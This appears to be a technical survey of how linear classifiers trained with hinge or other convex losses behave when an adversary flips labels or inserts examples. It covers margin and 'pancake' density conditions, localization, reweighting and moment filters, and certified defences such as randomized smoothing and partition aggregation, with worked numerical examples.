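In high dimensions, genuine feature vectors rarely point in similar directions. If vectors of length about 1 are spread evenly over d dimensions, a typical one has a component of only about 1/√d along any given direction. The combined pull of k flipped examples in that direction is therefore about k/√d, instead of the k it would be if they were all aligned with it. The adversary gains little by picking the examples with the largest components. With Gaussian features, the 5% of examples that extend farthest along a given direction have an average component of 2.3/√d. Talwar's general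 bound holds even if the adversary chooses the direction after seeing the data. For k flips, it is a constant times (√k + k log(2n/k)/√d).

The correct labels pull by about ργn and the false ones by about ηn/√d. If the margin γ is also a multiple of 1/√d, the dimension cancels when the two are compared, so the flip rate that training tolerates no longer shrinks as d grows.

Talwar's theorem for label flips assumes that the clean features come from an equal mixture of a few log-concave distributions. These are distributions whose density has a concave logarithm, such as Gaussians and uniform distributions over convex shapes. Each has a variance of at most about 1/d in every direction. The margin γ is at least C log(1/β)/√d for some constant C, and the centres of the distributions are not much farther from the origin than γ. Under these assumptions, hinge-loss training on the order of d log(1/γ)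 + log(1/β) examples gives an error of at most β on clean data, even if the adversary flips a constant fraction of the labels.

The condition on the centres matters because all the flipped examples from one cluster share the same component toward its centre. If that component has length μ, their combined pull is about ημn, so the flip rate can be at most of order γ/μ. If the centre's distance from the origin were 100 times the margin, the tolerable flip rate would fall to about 1%.

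#### An example with numbers

For example, the data might have 10,000 features and form two mirror-image Gaussian clusters, one for each class, with a standard deviation of 0.01 in every direction. If the centres lie 0.15 from the true hyperplane, on opposite sides, a typical feature vector has length 1.01. About 99.9% of the examples are at least 0.12 from the hyperplane, so γ = 0.12, and the few exceptions can count as corrupted. In every direction, 99.7% of the signed positions lie within 0.03 of their average, and so within 0.06 of each other. A pancake with τ = 0.06 around any of these examples therefore contains 99.7% of the data.

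Suppose the adversary flips 10% of the labels. Each of these pancakes still contains at least 89.7% of the examples with correct labels, and their combined pull is at least 0.897 × 0.87 × 0.12n, or about 0.093n. The flipped examples pull by at most about 0.018n, of which 0.015n comes from the component they share and the rest from chance alignment. Ignoring sampling error, the trained classifier therefore misclassifies at most about 0.4% of clean examples. The condition holds up to a flip rate of about 38%. If the adversary could instead insert examples of length 1 in a single direction, inserting 10% would create a pull of 0.1n, and the guarantee would no longer hold.

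The margin in this example is narrow compared with the length of the feature vectors but wide compared with the spread of each cluster. The centres are 30 standard deviations apart, whereas the corresponding ratio was below 10 in every data set that Suya and colleagues measured. With Talwar's constants, the training set must also contain hundreds of thousands of examples in 10,000 dimensions for the dense-pancake condition to carry over from the distribution. A random projection to about 1/γ² dimensions would reduce that number, but it is an open question whether the learner needs this step.

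#### Later versions

Adhikari and Zeng allow clusters of any spread σ, provided the margin grows with σ. For two classes, log-concave clusters and an error of 1%, their theorem requires a margin of at least 50σ. If the clusters are only assumed to have bounded variance, which allows more extreme values, the required margin rises to 113σ. Their learner first groups the examples into clusters and discards minority labels, and it tolerates a constant rate of nasty noise. Shen (2024) showed in *Efficient PAC Learning of Halfspaces with Constant Malicious Noise Rate* that reweighting the hinge loss makes it possible to tolerate a constant rate of malicious noise. A follow-up, *Attribute-Efficient PAC Learning of Sparse Halfspaces with Constant Malicious Noise Rate* (2025), extends this result to classifiers that use only a few of the features, and requires dense pancakes only for a restricted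 set of directions.

"Constant" in these theorems means only that the rate does not shrink with the margin or the target error. Adhikari and Zeng prove their result for rates up to 1 in 16,384 when there are two classes, and Shen for rates up to 1 in 2³², or about 1 in 4 billion. Shen made little effort to optimise this figure, but says that the method cannot tolerate rates close to one half.

### Why the error can be lower than the flip rate

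As shown earlier, no learner can guarantee an error below η if two admissible classifiers differ on a fraction 2η of the data. Talwar's theorem guarantees an error of β, which can be far below η. The two results are consistent because a margin and dense pancakes together rule out such pairs of classifiers.

To see why, suppose two classifiers both have margin γ and the first gives the clean labels. Examples on which they disagree have signed positions of at most −γ along the second classifier's unit weight vector, and all other examples have signed positions of at least γ. A pancake with τ ≤ γ/2 around a disputed example therefore contains only disputed examples. If the classifiers disagree on more than a share β of the data, at least one disputed example has a dense pancake. That pancake contains at least a share ρ of the data, so the classifiers disagree on at least that share.

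Two admissible classifiers thus differ either on at most β of the data or on at least ρ of it. When ρ is greater than 2η, the adversary cannot hide a difference larger than β. The clusters in the numerical example have ρ = 99.7%, so a flip rate of 10% is far too low to create a real ambiguity.

The correct sign of w is also clear from the data on the line. A positive w disagrees with 5% of the observed labels and a negative w with 95%, so a minimum-disagreement classifier would label every example correctly. Hinge-loss training fails there only because the flipped examples lie much farther from the boundary than the others.

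### Worst-case limits on convex losses

If the margin is the only assumption, the guarantees are much weaker. Ben-David and colleagues prove that a hinge-loss minimiser contradicts at most a fraction (1/γ + 1)η of the observed labels, and that for every convex loss there is a data set on which the minimiser contradicts at least half that fraction, capped at 50%. With γ = 0.05 and η = 1%, the worst case for the hinge loss is between 10.5% and 21%. No other convex loss can improve on the hinge loss by more than a factor of two, and some are much worse. The worst-case error grows with 1/γ² for the squared hinge loss and exponentially with 1/γ for the exponential loss, both of which penalise distant mistakes more heavily.

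The proof uses three groups of points on a line. In a version with γ = 0.05, 89% of the examples lie at 0.05 and are positive, 10% lie at −0.05 and are negative, and 1% lie at −1 and are negative. The adversary flips the labels of the last group. The true classifier, with w = 20 and b = 0, then has an average hinge loss of 0.21, because each flipped example has a loss of 21. The classifier with w = 0 and b = 1, which always predicts +1, has an average loss of 0.20, the lowest of any classifier. Flipping 1% of the labels therefore raises the error on clean data from zero to 11%.

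Long and Servedio (2011), in *Learning large-margin halfspaces with more malicious noise*, showed that minimising a convex loss cannot guarantee an error below ε on clean data when the rate of malicious noise is 16εγ, even with a regulariser such as λ‖w‖². For a margin of γ = 0.05 and ε = 1%, that rate is 0.8% of the examples.

In the construction, all the clean data is positive. A fraction 2ε of it lies at a distance of about γ along the first axis, and the rest lies at a distance of 1 along the second. The adversary places half of its examples at a distance of 1 along the first axis and labels them negative. Near w₁ = 0, the small clean group pulls the first weight up by about 2εγ, and the inserted examples pull it down by η/2. If the downward pull is larger, w₁ becomes negative and the classifier mislabels the whole small group. On average, this happens once η exceeds about 4εγ, and the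 larger constant in the theorem allows for chance variation in the sample. An adversary who only flips labels could do the same if enough genuine examples lay far out along the first axis.

The limit of order εγ comes from the same balance of pulls as Talwar's theorem. The pancakes around the small group contain only that group, so ρ is 2ε and ργ is 2εγ. The next table shows how the tolerable rate changes under stronger assumptions.

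| Assumptions about the data | Can wrong examples line up? | Tolerable rate |
|---|---|---|
| Margin γ only | Yes | Order of εγ |
| Margin γ and dense pancakes with constant ρ | Yes | Order of γ |
| Margin of order log(1/β)/√d, dense pancakes, well-spread features, flipped labels only | Hardly | Constant |

Long and Servedio also gave an efficient algorithm that does slightly better than any convex loss. It builds its classifier from majority votes of random hyperplanes and tolerates malicious noise at a rate of order εγ√log(1/γ). At γ = 0.05 the extra factor of √log(1/γ) is about 1.7, so moving away from convex losses would help much less here than better-spread features would.

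Minimising a convex loss can fail even under mild label noise if the features are badly placed. *Distribution-Independent PAC Learning of Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (2019) proves that under Massart noise, where chance decides which labels the adversary may flip, this method can fail to give any useful error guarantee even when the margin is large. The construction uses only two dimensions, where examples can easily line up.

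### Neither the margin nor the spread is enough alone

Well-spread features without a margin do not bring the error below the flip rate either. The distributions theorists usually study in this setting are log-concave and isotropic (mean zero, with the same variance in every direction). Balcan and Haghtalab explain that these distributions cannot have a margin, because the share of examples within distance γ of any hyperplane through the origin is proportional to γ. Talwar assumes both spread and a margin, using several clusters whose centres lie away from the boundary.

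Frei, Cao and Gu (2020), in *Agnostic Learning of Halfspaces with Gradient Descent via Soft Margins*, analysed gradient descent on convex losses under each assumption separately. They bound the error by about η/γ with a margin and no other condition on the features, and by about √η for isotropic log-concave features without a margin. The square root arises because the true classifier incurs loss on the many examples near its boundary as well as on the false labels. Increasing the length of w reduces the loss on correct labels near the boundary but increases it on the false ones, and the best compromise has a loss of order √η.

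Ji, Ahn and colleagues (2022) showed in *Agnostic Learnability of Halfspaces via Logistic Loss* that an error of order √η is sometimes unavoidable for the logistic loss. They built a two-dimensional distribution in which mislabelled squares and thin strips along the boundary together turn the best w by an angle of order √η. The density of this distribution jumps at the edges of the squares and strips. If the density changes smoothly with direction, the error falls to order η, up to a logarithmic factor. They also cite a proof that, for log-concave features, no convex loss can guarantee an error below order η log(1/η). Thus a margin or a good spread alone gives errors above the flip rate, but the error can be far below it when the data have both.

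### Checking the conditions on real data

The learner can bound the influence of the flipped examples from the features alone. A lemma of Shen's shows that the hereditary sum norm of any k examples is at most √(kΛ), where Λ is the largest value of Σ(u·xᵢ)² over unit vectors u. This value is the largest eigenvalue of Σxᵢxᵢᵀ, so standard software can compute it quickly.

For the data on the line, Λ is 0.0524n, so flipping 5% of the labels can create a pull of at most 0.051n. The correct labels at 0.05 pull by only 0.0475n, so the check rightly gives no guarantee. For the two Gaussian clusters, the bound at a flip rate of 10% is 0.048n, below the 0.093n from the correct labels. The bound certifies flip rates up to about 25% for these clusters, while a calculation based on their known shape certifies up to 38%.

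The pancakes are harder to check because an example's signed position depends on its label. Talwar points out that the proof requires dense pancakes only in the direction of the w that training returned. A learner that has some examples with trusted labels can project them onto w and count how many have enough others nearby. However, the same examples would also give a direct estimate of the classifier's error, so the count is mainly useful for explaining a good result.

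The learner cannot use observed labels to confirm that β is smaller than η. With a flip rate of η, the measured share of examples in any pancake can be wrong by up to η, and up to ηn examples have their pancakes in the wrong place. The learner also has to assume the clean margin rather than measure it, because a single flipped label can change the apparent margin completely.

### What random flips do

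When chance chooses the false labels, they mostly make w shorter. Lee and Barber (2022), in *Binary classification with corrupted labels*, studied learners that minimise a convex loss on such labels without any correction. Flipping each label with probability η is equivalent to replacing it, with probability 2η, by the result of a fair coin toss. The average loss on the observed labels then has the expected value

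(1 − 2η) · (clean loss + λR(w)), with λ = 2η/(1 − 2η),

where R(w) is the average loss that w would have on purely random labels. Confident predictions are expensive when labels are random, so R(w) grows roughly in proportion to ‖w‖. Random flips therefore act much like the penalty on ‖w‖² in a soft-margin SVM. At a flip rate of 5%, λ is about 0.11.

In the one-dimensional example, random flips multiply the total pull of the clean labels at w = 0 by 1 − 2η on average. At any flip rate below 50%, this leaves the direction of the pull unchanged, so training on a large sample would still return a positive w, whereas the adversary needed to flip only 5% of the labels to prevent that. Random flips can do more harm on other data. Long and Servedio had shown earlier that they defeat a broad class of boosting methods based on convex losses, on data sets whose margin is chosen to suit the flip rate.

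A few random flips can even help. If the clean labels are separable, the logistic loss has no minimum, because making a separating w longer always reduces it. Enough false labels give the loss a minimum. Lee and Barber bound the excess loss on clean data at noise rate η by a constant times √η + √(d log n/n)/√η. The first term is the bias from the false labels, and the second is the sampling error, which a shorter w reduces. Their sum is smallest when η is of order √(d log n/n), so the helpful amount of noise shrinks as the training set grows.

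The simulation used 50 features, the logistic loss and flip rates from 0 to 20%. A small share of random flips clearly reduced the loss on test data with 400 training examples, but had no noticeable benefit with 2,000. The theory covers the logistic or hinge loss on new data, not the number of mistakes, and it assumes many more examples than features. Increasing λ in the soft-margin SVM also shortens w, without any false labels.

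## Filtering and reweighting examples before the final fit

Ordinary hinge-loss training gives every example the same weight. A learner can instead discard suspicious examples, or give them less weight, before fitting the final classifier. Many filters use only the features, for example by removing points unusually far from the rest. These filters work against an adversary who invents examples, but flipping a label leaves the features unchanged, so they remove the same examples whether or not any labels were flipped.

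A method has to use both the labels and the positions of examples to limit the effect of flipped labels. Nearest-neighbour relabelling compares each example's label with the labels of nearby examples. Localization fits a hyperplane to the labelled examples, then decides which examples to keep by their distance from it.

### Localization

Awasthi, Balcan and Long (2013), in *The Power of Localization for Efficiently Learning Linear Separators with Noise*, assume that the features come from an isotropic log-concave distribution with variance 1 in every direction, and that the true hyperplane passes through the origin. The learner starts from a unit vector less than 90 degrees from the true normal. For almost any vector, either it or its opposite qualifies, so the learner can run from both and keep the classifier that disagrees with fewer labels. It then repeats three steps.

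1. Among the vectors w within distance r of the current one, find the w that minimises the average of max(0, 1 − y(w·x)/s), and rescale it to length 1. This is the hinge loss with an adjustable scale s.
2. Draw new examples and keep only those in a band around the new hyperplane, where |w·x| < b.
3. Shrink r, s and b by a constant factor, and return to the first step with the examples from the band.

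The number of rounds grows only with log(1/ε), where ε is the target error.

#### Why a rough fit in the band is enough

Suppose the features are standard Gaussian and the current hyperplane is 0.1 radians, or 5.7 degrees, from the true one. The current hyperplane then misclassifies 3.2% of all points. The band of points within b = 0.2 of it contains 16% of the data but 98% of these mistakes.

If r = 0.1, the next fit can turn the hyperplane at most about 5.7 degrees further. Outside the band, the new hyperplane disagrees with the true one on at most about 0.14% of the data. The learner can therefore halve the overall error to 1.6% by reducing the error inside the band to about 9%.

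The drawback is that the adversary can put all its flips in the band. If 0.1% of all labels are flipped and all are in the band, they make up 0.6% of its labels. Each time the error halves, the band halves and this share doubles. By the time the overall error is 0.1%, the band contains 0.5% of the data, and a fifth of its labels may be flipped. Localization therefore cannot push the error far below the flip rate.

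#### Why flipped examples in the band pull weakly

Flipped labels damage an ordinary hinge-loss fit most when the examples are far from the hyperplane. The band excludes every example far from the current hyperplane, whatever its label.

Examples inside the band can be far from the origin, and in 100 dimensions a typical one has length 10. But a long vector in the band is almost parallel to the current hyperplane, and the next fit cannot turn the hyperplane enough to leave many such examples far from it. In the Gaussian example, the root-mean-square value of w·x in the band is at most about 0.15 for every permitted w, compared with 1 for a unit vector over the whole data set.

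Let ν be the share of false labels in the band and D the root-mean-square value of w·x there. Flipping a label changes the loss on that example by at most 2|w·x|/s. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, all the flips together change the average loss by at most

(2/s) · D · √ν.

D is at most a constant times √(r² + b²). Since r, b and s shrink together, D/s stays bounded from round to round. The share ν is at most a constant times η/ε, so if η is a small enough fraction of ε, the observed loss stays close to the clean loss in every round. The scale s is small compared with b, so the true classifier has a low clean loss in the band. The learner's fit must then also have a low clean loss, so it makes few mistakes.

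#### The guarantee and its constant

Awasthi and colleagues prove that the algorithm runs in polynomial time and reaches error ε on clean data whenever the flip rate η is below Cε, for some constant C. The best earlier polynomial-time method for these distributions tolerated a flip rate of order ε³/log(1/ε). For ε = 1%, ignoring constants, the earlier method tolerates a flip rate of 0.00002%, while localization tolerates 1%.

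An error of order η cannot be improved, because these distributions have no margin, so two hyperplanes can differ on a fraction 2η of the data. Localization also needs examples close to the boundary. If the data had a margin, a very narrow band around a nearly correct hyperplane would be almost empty.

The theorem does not give a value for C, and the proof yields only a small one. In the Gaussian example, the step from 3.2% to 1.6% error is guaranteed only if at most about one label in 7,000 is false, even with the best choice of s and a sharper calculation than the Cauchy–Schwarz bound. Later rounds are scaled-down copies of this one, so with these settings the guarantee does not extend below an error of roughly 100 times the flip rate. The algorithm may do much better in practice.

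Localization also saves labels, because the learner needs them only for examples in the band. The number of labels grows as a power of log(1/ε), while the number of unlabelled examples grows as a power of 1/ε. But the theorem assumes that the adversary fixes its rule for mislabelling before anyone draws the examples. If an adversary with a fixed number of flips could predict which labels the learner will request, it could use all its flips on those labels.

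If the adversary can replace whole examples, it can insert one that lies in the band but is extremely long, so its loss outweighs that of many correct examples. To counter this, Awasthi and colleagues add a filter that gives less weight to examples that inflate the variance in directions near the current w. The filter is unnecessary when the adversary only flips labels.

### Rare classes

A hyperplane through the centre of log-concave data leaves a substantial share of the points on each side. Separating 5% spam from 95% harmless messages is harder, since it needs a hyperplane well away from the centre. If the smaller class is a share p of the data, the adversary can concentrate its flips there, raising the flip rate around that class from η to about η/p. Until 2026, the best polynomial-time guarantee for such hyperplanes under general log-concave distributions was an error of order √η, ignoring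 logarithmic factors.

*Robust Learning of Multi-Index Models under Logconcave Distributions via Weak Partial Learners* (Diakonikolas, Kane and Ma, 2026) reduced this to η times logarithmic factors. A second version of the algorithm removes the logarithmic factors, but its running time grows slightly faster than any power of 1/ε. Both versions divide the space into convex regions, find a weak predictor in each, and combine the predictors by boosting.

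*Proper Agnostic Learning of Affine Halfspaces under Log-Concave Marginals* (Zheng, 2026) removed the logarithms with a polynomial-time algorithm that achieves an error of Cη + ε. The algorithm outputs a single hyperplane and does not need to know the mean or covariance of the features. This error is measured against the observed labels, so the error on clean data can be higher by at most η.

The method first estimates the mean and covariance of the smaller class from its noisy labels. It uses these to find a region where the two classes are roughly balanced, then trains there. For example, if a fraction p = 5% of messages are spam and the adversary flips 0.5% of all labels, a region with 10% of the messages may have up to 5% false labels. A learner that handles balanced problems well has an error of order 5% inside the region. Zheng proves that, if this error is small enough, the hyperplane's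 error on all messages is of order p times its error in the region. Here that is 5% of 5%, or 0.25%, so the overall error is again of the order of the flip rate.

### Features with only two values

Word features are either present or absent, so the examples lie on the corners of a hypercube. Localization fails on such data because the number of examples in a band around the hyperplane need not shrink in proportion to the band's width. With features of ±1 and w = (1, 0, …, 0), every point is at distance 1 from the hyperplane, so any narrower band is empty. With w = (1, 1, 0, …, 0)/√2, half of the corners lie on the hyperplane, so every band contains at least half of the data.

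Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues (2025), in *A Fully Polynomial-Time Algorithm for Robustly Learning Halfspaces over the Hypercube*, gave the first method for this setting whose running time is polynomial in both d and 1/ε. They assume that every feature is an independent fair coin toss. Their algorithm looks for a few features with large weights and estimates those weights while treating the combined effect of all the others as Gaussian noise. It then fits the small weights by minimising a convex loss, the hinge loss, which again tracks the number of mistakes because a sum of many small independent terms is almost Gaussian. The algorithm also uses linear programming to try to separate the data with the few important features alone, in case the others don't matter.

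The error bound is of order η^(1/25) + ε. At a flip rate η of 1%, η^(1/25) is 83%, and it falls to 10% only when η = 10⁻²⁵. Chandrasekaran and colleagues say the exponent may be improvable. For now, the theorem shows that polynomial time is possible in principle but gives no useful guarantee for real text, where words are not independent and do not each appear in half of the examples.

### Reweighted hinge loss

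Shen's three-step algorithm takes the variance filter from localization and applies it only once, to all the data. Shen studied the same setting as Talwar, with log-concave clusters, a margin γ and an adversary who may replace examples.

1. Discard examples whose feature vectors are extremely long.
2. Find weights q₁, …, qₙ between 0 and 1 that add up to at least (1 − ξ)n and satisfy (1/n) Σ qᵢ(u·xᵢ)² ≤ V² for every unit vector u. Here ξ is an upper limit on the share of corrupted examples, and V² is a limit that the clean data are known to meet.
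3. Minimise the hinge loss with these weights over all w with ‖w‖ ≤ 1/γ.

Suitable weights exist, because giving clean examples weight 1 and corrupted ones weight 0 meets both conditions. The learner cannot identify those weights, but under any weights that meet the conditions, the total pull of the corrupted examples is at most V√ξ · n, again by Cauchy–Schwarz.

Reweighting restores the guarantee that ordinary hinge-loss training lost on the previous section's two Gaussian clusters, when the inserted examples had a combined pull of 0.1n. For these clusters V is about 0.15, so at a corruption rate of 10% the weights reduce that pull to at most 0.048n. Reweighting may also remove up to a tenth of the total weight from correct examples, but those in each dense pancake still pull by at least 0.083n, which is more than the inserted examples can. The same calculation gives a guarantee for corruption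 rates up to about 18%.

#### What the weights do against flips

If the adversary has only flipped labels, the features are unchanged, so giving every example a weight of 1 already meets the variance limit. The program then doesn't need to reduce any weight, and any reductions it makes don't depend on the labels. In the two-cluster example, the same variance bound gives unweighted training a guarantee for flip rates up to about 25%. With weights, the guarantee only covers flip rates up to 18%, because the program might discard correct examples.

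*Attribute-Efficient PAC Learning of Sparse Halfspaces with Constant Malicious Noise Rate* describes label noise as "unattended" by its filter and relies on the hinge loss to handle it. When the adversary can only flip labels, the paper drops the weights, removes examples with extreme feature values, and then minimises the ordinary hinge loss.

The paper is mainly about classifiers that depend on only a few of the features. For these, the number of examples needed grows with the square of the number of relevant features, but only logarithmically with d. Ignoring logarithms, 30 relevant words out of 100,000 would require about 900 examples instead of 100,000. Limiting the variance in directions that combine few features is enough, but finding the worst such direction is NP-hard. The algorithm therefore enforces a slightly stricter limit, which it can check in polynomial time by solving a semidefinite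 program, a type of convex optimisation problem.

#### What a constant of 2⁻³² means

Shen's theorem allows a corruption rate of only 2⁻³². For 100 features, a target error of 1% and 99% confidence, it requires about 840 billion training examples, of which only roughly 195 may be corrupt. It also requires a margin of about 85 times the standard deviation of a cluster.

These numbers mostly reflect loose constants in the proofs. The last inequality in Shen's proof would already allow 2⁻²⁸, sixteen times as much. The August 2026 revision of the sparse paper states its main theorem with 2⁻²⁸ and says that more careful constants would give 2⁻⁹/K² for K clusters, or one example in 2,048 for two clusters. Yet its theorem for label flips alone gives only 2⁻³², even though no feature vectors are corrupted in that setting.

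Someone who wants a guarantee for a particular data set would do better to calculate the pulls directly, as with the two clusters.

### What a variance filter misses

The square root in the bound V√ξ · n makes it much weaker than a bound proportional to ξ when corruption is rare. Li showed that filters that limit only the variance cannot avoid this square root.

Suppose the clean data have standard deviation σ in some direction, and the adversary places a fraction η of the n training examples at distance σ/√η from the centre. These examples add η · σ²/η = σ² to the variance, which is no more than the clean data contribute. Their combined pull is ηn · σ/√η = σ√η · n. At η = 1%, they are ten standard deviations from the centre and pull ten times as hard as the same number of examples at distance σ.

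A variance filter might still happen to discard the false examples. Li's construction rules this out by placing genuine examples at the same distance from the centre, in two small clusters on opposite sides that together hold a fraction 2η of the data. The adversary draws its false examples from the same two clusters, so a filter that ignores labels cannot tell them from the genuine ones. The filter can also remove only a limited amount of weight, so on average at least a third of the false examples' pull remains.

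#### Using higher moments

A filter can also limit the average of (u·x)⁴ or of higher even powers, which are called moments. At η = 1%, the false examples ten standard deviations out add 100σ⁴ to the fourth moment, whereas Gaussian data have a fourth moment of 3σ⁴. To escape such a filter, the adversary has to move them closer in, where they pull less. Li gives an algorithm that limits moments up to order 2t and reduces the pull to at most

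C · t · σ · η^(1 − 1/(2t)) · n,

where C is a constant. The table shows the effect at η = 1%, leaving out C, σ and n.

| Highest moment limited | η^(1 − 1/(2t)) | With the factor t |
|---|---|---|
| Second (t = 1) | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Fourth (t = 2) | 0.032 | 0.063 |
| Sixth (t = 3) | 0.022 | 0.065 |
| Eighth (t = 4) | 0.018 | 0.071 |

At this rate, the bound stops improving after the fourth moment. At η = 0.01%, limiting the fourth moment reduces the bound from 0.010 to 0.002, and limiting the eighth reduces it to about 0.0013. The running time is n raised to a power that grows with t, so even limiting the fourth moment takes a lot of computation on a large training set. For any t, the tolerated corruption rate is at most a quarter of the pancakes' density, and therefore at most 25%.

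The clean data must also meet the limit. In Li's construction, the genuine examples in the two distant clusters inflate the fourth moment as well, so a filter strict enough to exclude the false examples also excludes the genuine ones.

#### Moments and the margin

Shen's theorem requires a margin that grows with log(1/ε), so a user who wants a lower error needs better-separated data. Shen considers this requirement unnatural and expects that combining the method with localization would remove it. Li attributes the requirement to a deeper problem, arguing that low moments give little information about the outer parts of a distribution.

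The mean and variance alone do not imply that any data lie more than one standard deviation from the centre, because half of the points could be at +σ and half at −σ. A distribution on three points can match the first four moments of a Gaussian with no mass beyond 1.73σ, and one on four points can match the first six with none beyond 2.33σ. A method that uses moments to prove that the outer pancakes are dense therefore needs either more moments as ε falls, with a running time of about n^(log(1/ε)), or a margin that grows at least as fast as √log(1/ε).

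This argument fits Shen's method less well than the square-root argument does. Shen's proof derives the density of the pancakes from the assumption that the clusters are log-concave, and the algorithm never has to certify that density.

Both of Li's results apply only to methods that compute weights once, from the moments of the features. They do not cover localization, which computes a new band in every round, though whether localization can avoid the growing margin is an open question. They also do not cover a learner that uses labels to choose its weights, as a defense against flips should. An adversary could flip half of the labels in Li's two distant clusters and create the same pull of σ√η · n without changing any moment of the features. A learner that compared the labels within each cluster would find them evenly split and could leave out both clusters, losing a fraction 2η of its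 data.

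## Guarantees for single predictions instead of repaired labels

A user can also leave the observed labels as they are and check one prediction at a time. A stability certificate proves that the learner would have made the same prediction no matter which k or fewer of its training labels were changed. If the adversary flipped at most k labels, the clean labels differ from the observed ones in at most k places, so the learner would have made the same prediction from clean data, even though nobody knows which labels are false.

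RobustRange, described earlier, bounds the number of changes after which some hyperplane would give a different prediction, whereas a stability certificate applies to the classifier that a particular learner returns.

### Voting over randomly flipped labels

Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing*, obtain certificates by adding label noise of their own. Their smoothed classifier returns the more likely prediction at x when each observed label is randomly flipped with probability q before training. Let p be the probability of that prediction over the random flips.

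If an adversary changes r labels first, the random flips partly hide the change. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how easily one can tell two distributions apart, is r(1 − 2q) ln((1 − q)/q) between the noisy label sets with and without the change. To reverse the vote, the adversary must push the winning prediction's probability from p down to ½, which takes a divergence of at least −½ ln(4p(1 − p)). The prediction is therefore safe as long as

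r ≤ −ln(4p(1 − p)) / (2(1 − 2q) ln((1 − q)/q)).

With p = 99%, this covers 4 flips at q = 0.3 and 80 at q = 0.45. But noisier labels also make the vote closer, so a larger q does not always help.

No feasible number of training runs could estimate p precisely enough, because covering 100 flips at q = 0.3 requires p to be within about 10⁻³⁰ of 1. Rosenfeld and colleagues avoid sampling by training with least squares instead of the hinge loss. If the labels are 0 and 1, the score at x is then Σ αᵢyᵢ, where the weights αᵢ depend on x, the training features and the regularisation parameter λ, but not on the labels. The classifier predicts 1 if the score is at least ½. Under random flips, the score is a sum of independent random terms, so the Chernoff bound limits the probability that it falls on the wrong side of ½. Computing the bound only requires minimising a convex function of one variable.

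The proof holds only if λ does not depend on the labels. In their experiments, however, Rosenfeld and colleagues set λ partly by how well a least-squares fit matched the training labels. An adversary's flips could therefore change λ, which the certificates do not cover.

The next table shows certified accuracy on the digits 1 and 7, with 13,007 training images. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly, with a guarantee that the stated number of flips cannot change the prediction. The adversary may choose different flips for each test image. The second column shows the accuracy under a simple attack of an ordinary linear classifier that uses features from a neural network. A better attack could lower this accuracy further.

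| Flips | Ordinary classifier, attacked | Smoothed, q = 0.3 | Smoothed, q = 0.4 | Smoothed, q = 0.475 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.0% | 94.0% | 86.6% | 72.9% |
| 100 | 91.6% | 89.2% | 82.5% | 71.2% |
| 500 | 46.7% | 74.7% | 71.5% | 68.7% |
| 1,000 | 15.0% | 57.3% | 62.8% | 66.7% |
| 2,000 | 0.7% | 40.9% | 50.7% | 63.8% |

Smoothing considerably reduces clean accuracy, from 99.1% for the ordinary classifier to 94.5% for the smoothed one in Rosenfeld and colleagues' results. Larger values of q reduce it much more. A classifier that always gives the same answer would score about 50% however many labels were flipped.

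Smoothing helped more on 1,800 photographs of dogs and fish. Flipping 23 or fewer training labels could change the ordinary classifier's answer on over 99% of the test images, while the smoothed classifier had a certified accuracy of 81.3% at 23 flips.

### Voting over disjoint parts

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, divide the training labels into disjoint parts, train one classifier on each, and return the majority vote. They sort the examples by their features before assigning them to parts, so flipping a label cannot move an example to another part. Unlike in SubSVMs, one flip can therefore change at most one vote.

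Suppose there are 51 parts, and 40 classifiers vote +1 while 11 vote −1. If the adversary changes 14 of the +1 votes, the result is 26 to 25 and the prediction stays +1. A 15th change makes it 25 to 26 and changes the prediction to −1. The certificate therefore covers 14 flips. With two classes, it covers just under half the gap between the two vote counts, so even a unanimous vote of 51 parts covers only 25 flips.

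Using more parts raises this ceiling but leaves each voter with fewer labels. Levine and Feizi partly make up for this by letting every voter use features learned from all the unlabelled examples, which the adversary has not changed. The table shows their results for data with ten classes. The last column gives the largest number of flips at which certified accuracy is at least 50%.

| Data set | Parts | Labels per part | Accuracy of one voter | Accuracy of the vote | Median certified flips |
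|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 50 | 80.8% | 95.6% | 485 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 20 | 57.7% | 93.9% | 645 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1,000 | 89.1% | 90.9% | 25 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 200 | 86.3% | 90.3% | 124 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 50 | 75.8% | 89.0% | 392 |

On CIFAR-10, the voters were linear classifiers on fixed features. Using 1,000 parts instead of 50 lowered accuracy by about two percentage points and raised the median certificate from 25 flips to 392. Rosenfeld and colleagues' smoothed classifier reached 175 on the same data.

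These figures come from models trained on clean labels, and an attack can shrink the certificate. If the vote on clean labels is 40 to 11 and the adversary changes seven votes, the user sees 33 to 18, which covers exactly seven flips. After eight changes, the vote is 32 to 19, which covers only six. The prediction is still the same, but a user who allows for eight flips can no longer be sure of it. To still have a certificate for k flips after an attack with k flips, a prediction needs a clean certificate for 2k. The median of 392 on CIFAR-10 therefore corresponds to a budget of 196 flips.

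Other versions of this defence use overlapping subsets. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) describes one, based on bagging, whose guarantees hold only with high probability. Levine and Feizi calculate that disjoint subsets give the adversary little extra influence. With 60,000 examples, 50 labels per voter and 200 flips, the adversary can affect at most 16.7% of the voters if the subsets are disjoint, compared with an average of 15.4% if each voter has a random subset.

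#### One label per voter

To distinguish the digits 1 and 7, Levine and Feizi gave each voter only one label. They first divided the images into two clusters without using any labels. A voter whose example is labelled 1 then assigns the label 1 to that example's cluster and 7 to the other. The resulting classifier compares a new image with the two cluster centres, so it is linear. Its accuracy was 95.5%, and its certificates covered 5,952 flips, or 45.8% of the labels.

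As with the majority vote in tight clusters, the labels are needed only to decide which cluster belongs to which class. That vote was about 12,456 to 551.

### Computing the certificate exactly

A voter in a partition vote often needs more than one flip to change its answer, but the certificate assumes that one is enough. If each of the 40 winning voters needs at least three flips, the adversary must make 45 flips to change 15 of them, and the certificate rises from 14 to 44. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, published in April 2026, makes this calculation in polynomial time. With two classes, the learner starts with the voters that need the fewest flips and adds up those flips until the vote would reverse. With more classes, the calculation becomes a form of the knapsack problem, because a voter can switch to any of several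 answers.

The harder task is to find how many flips each voter can withstand. *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* (2024) solved this exactly for SVMs with a mixed-integer program, but that method is practical for only a few hundred training examples. The 2026 paper makes the problem easy by regularising the SVM heavily.

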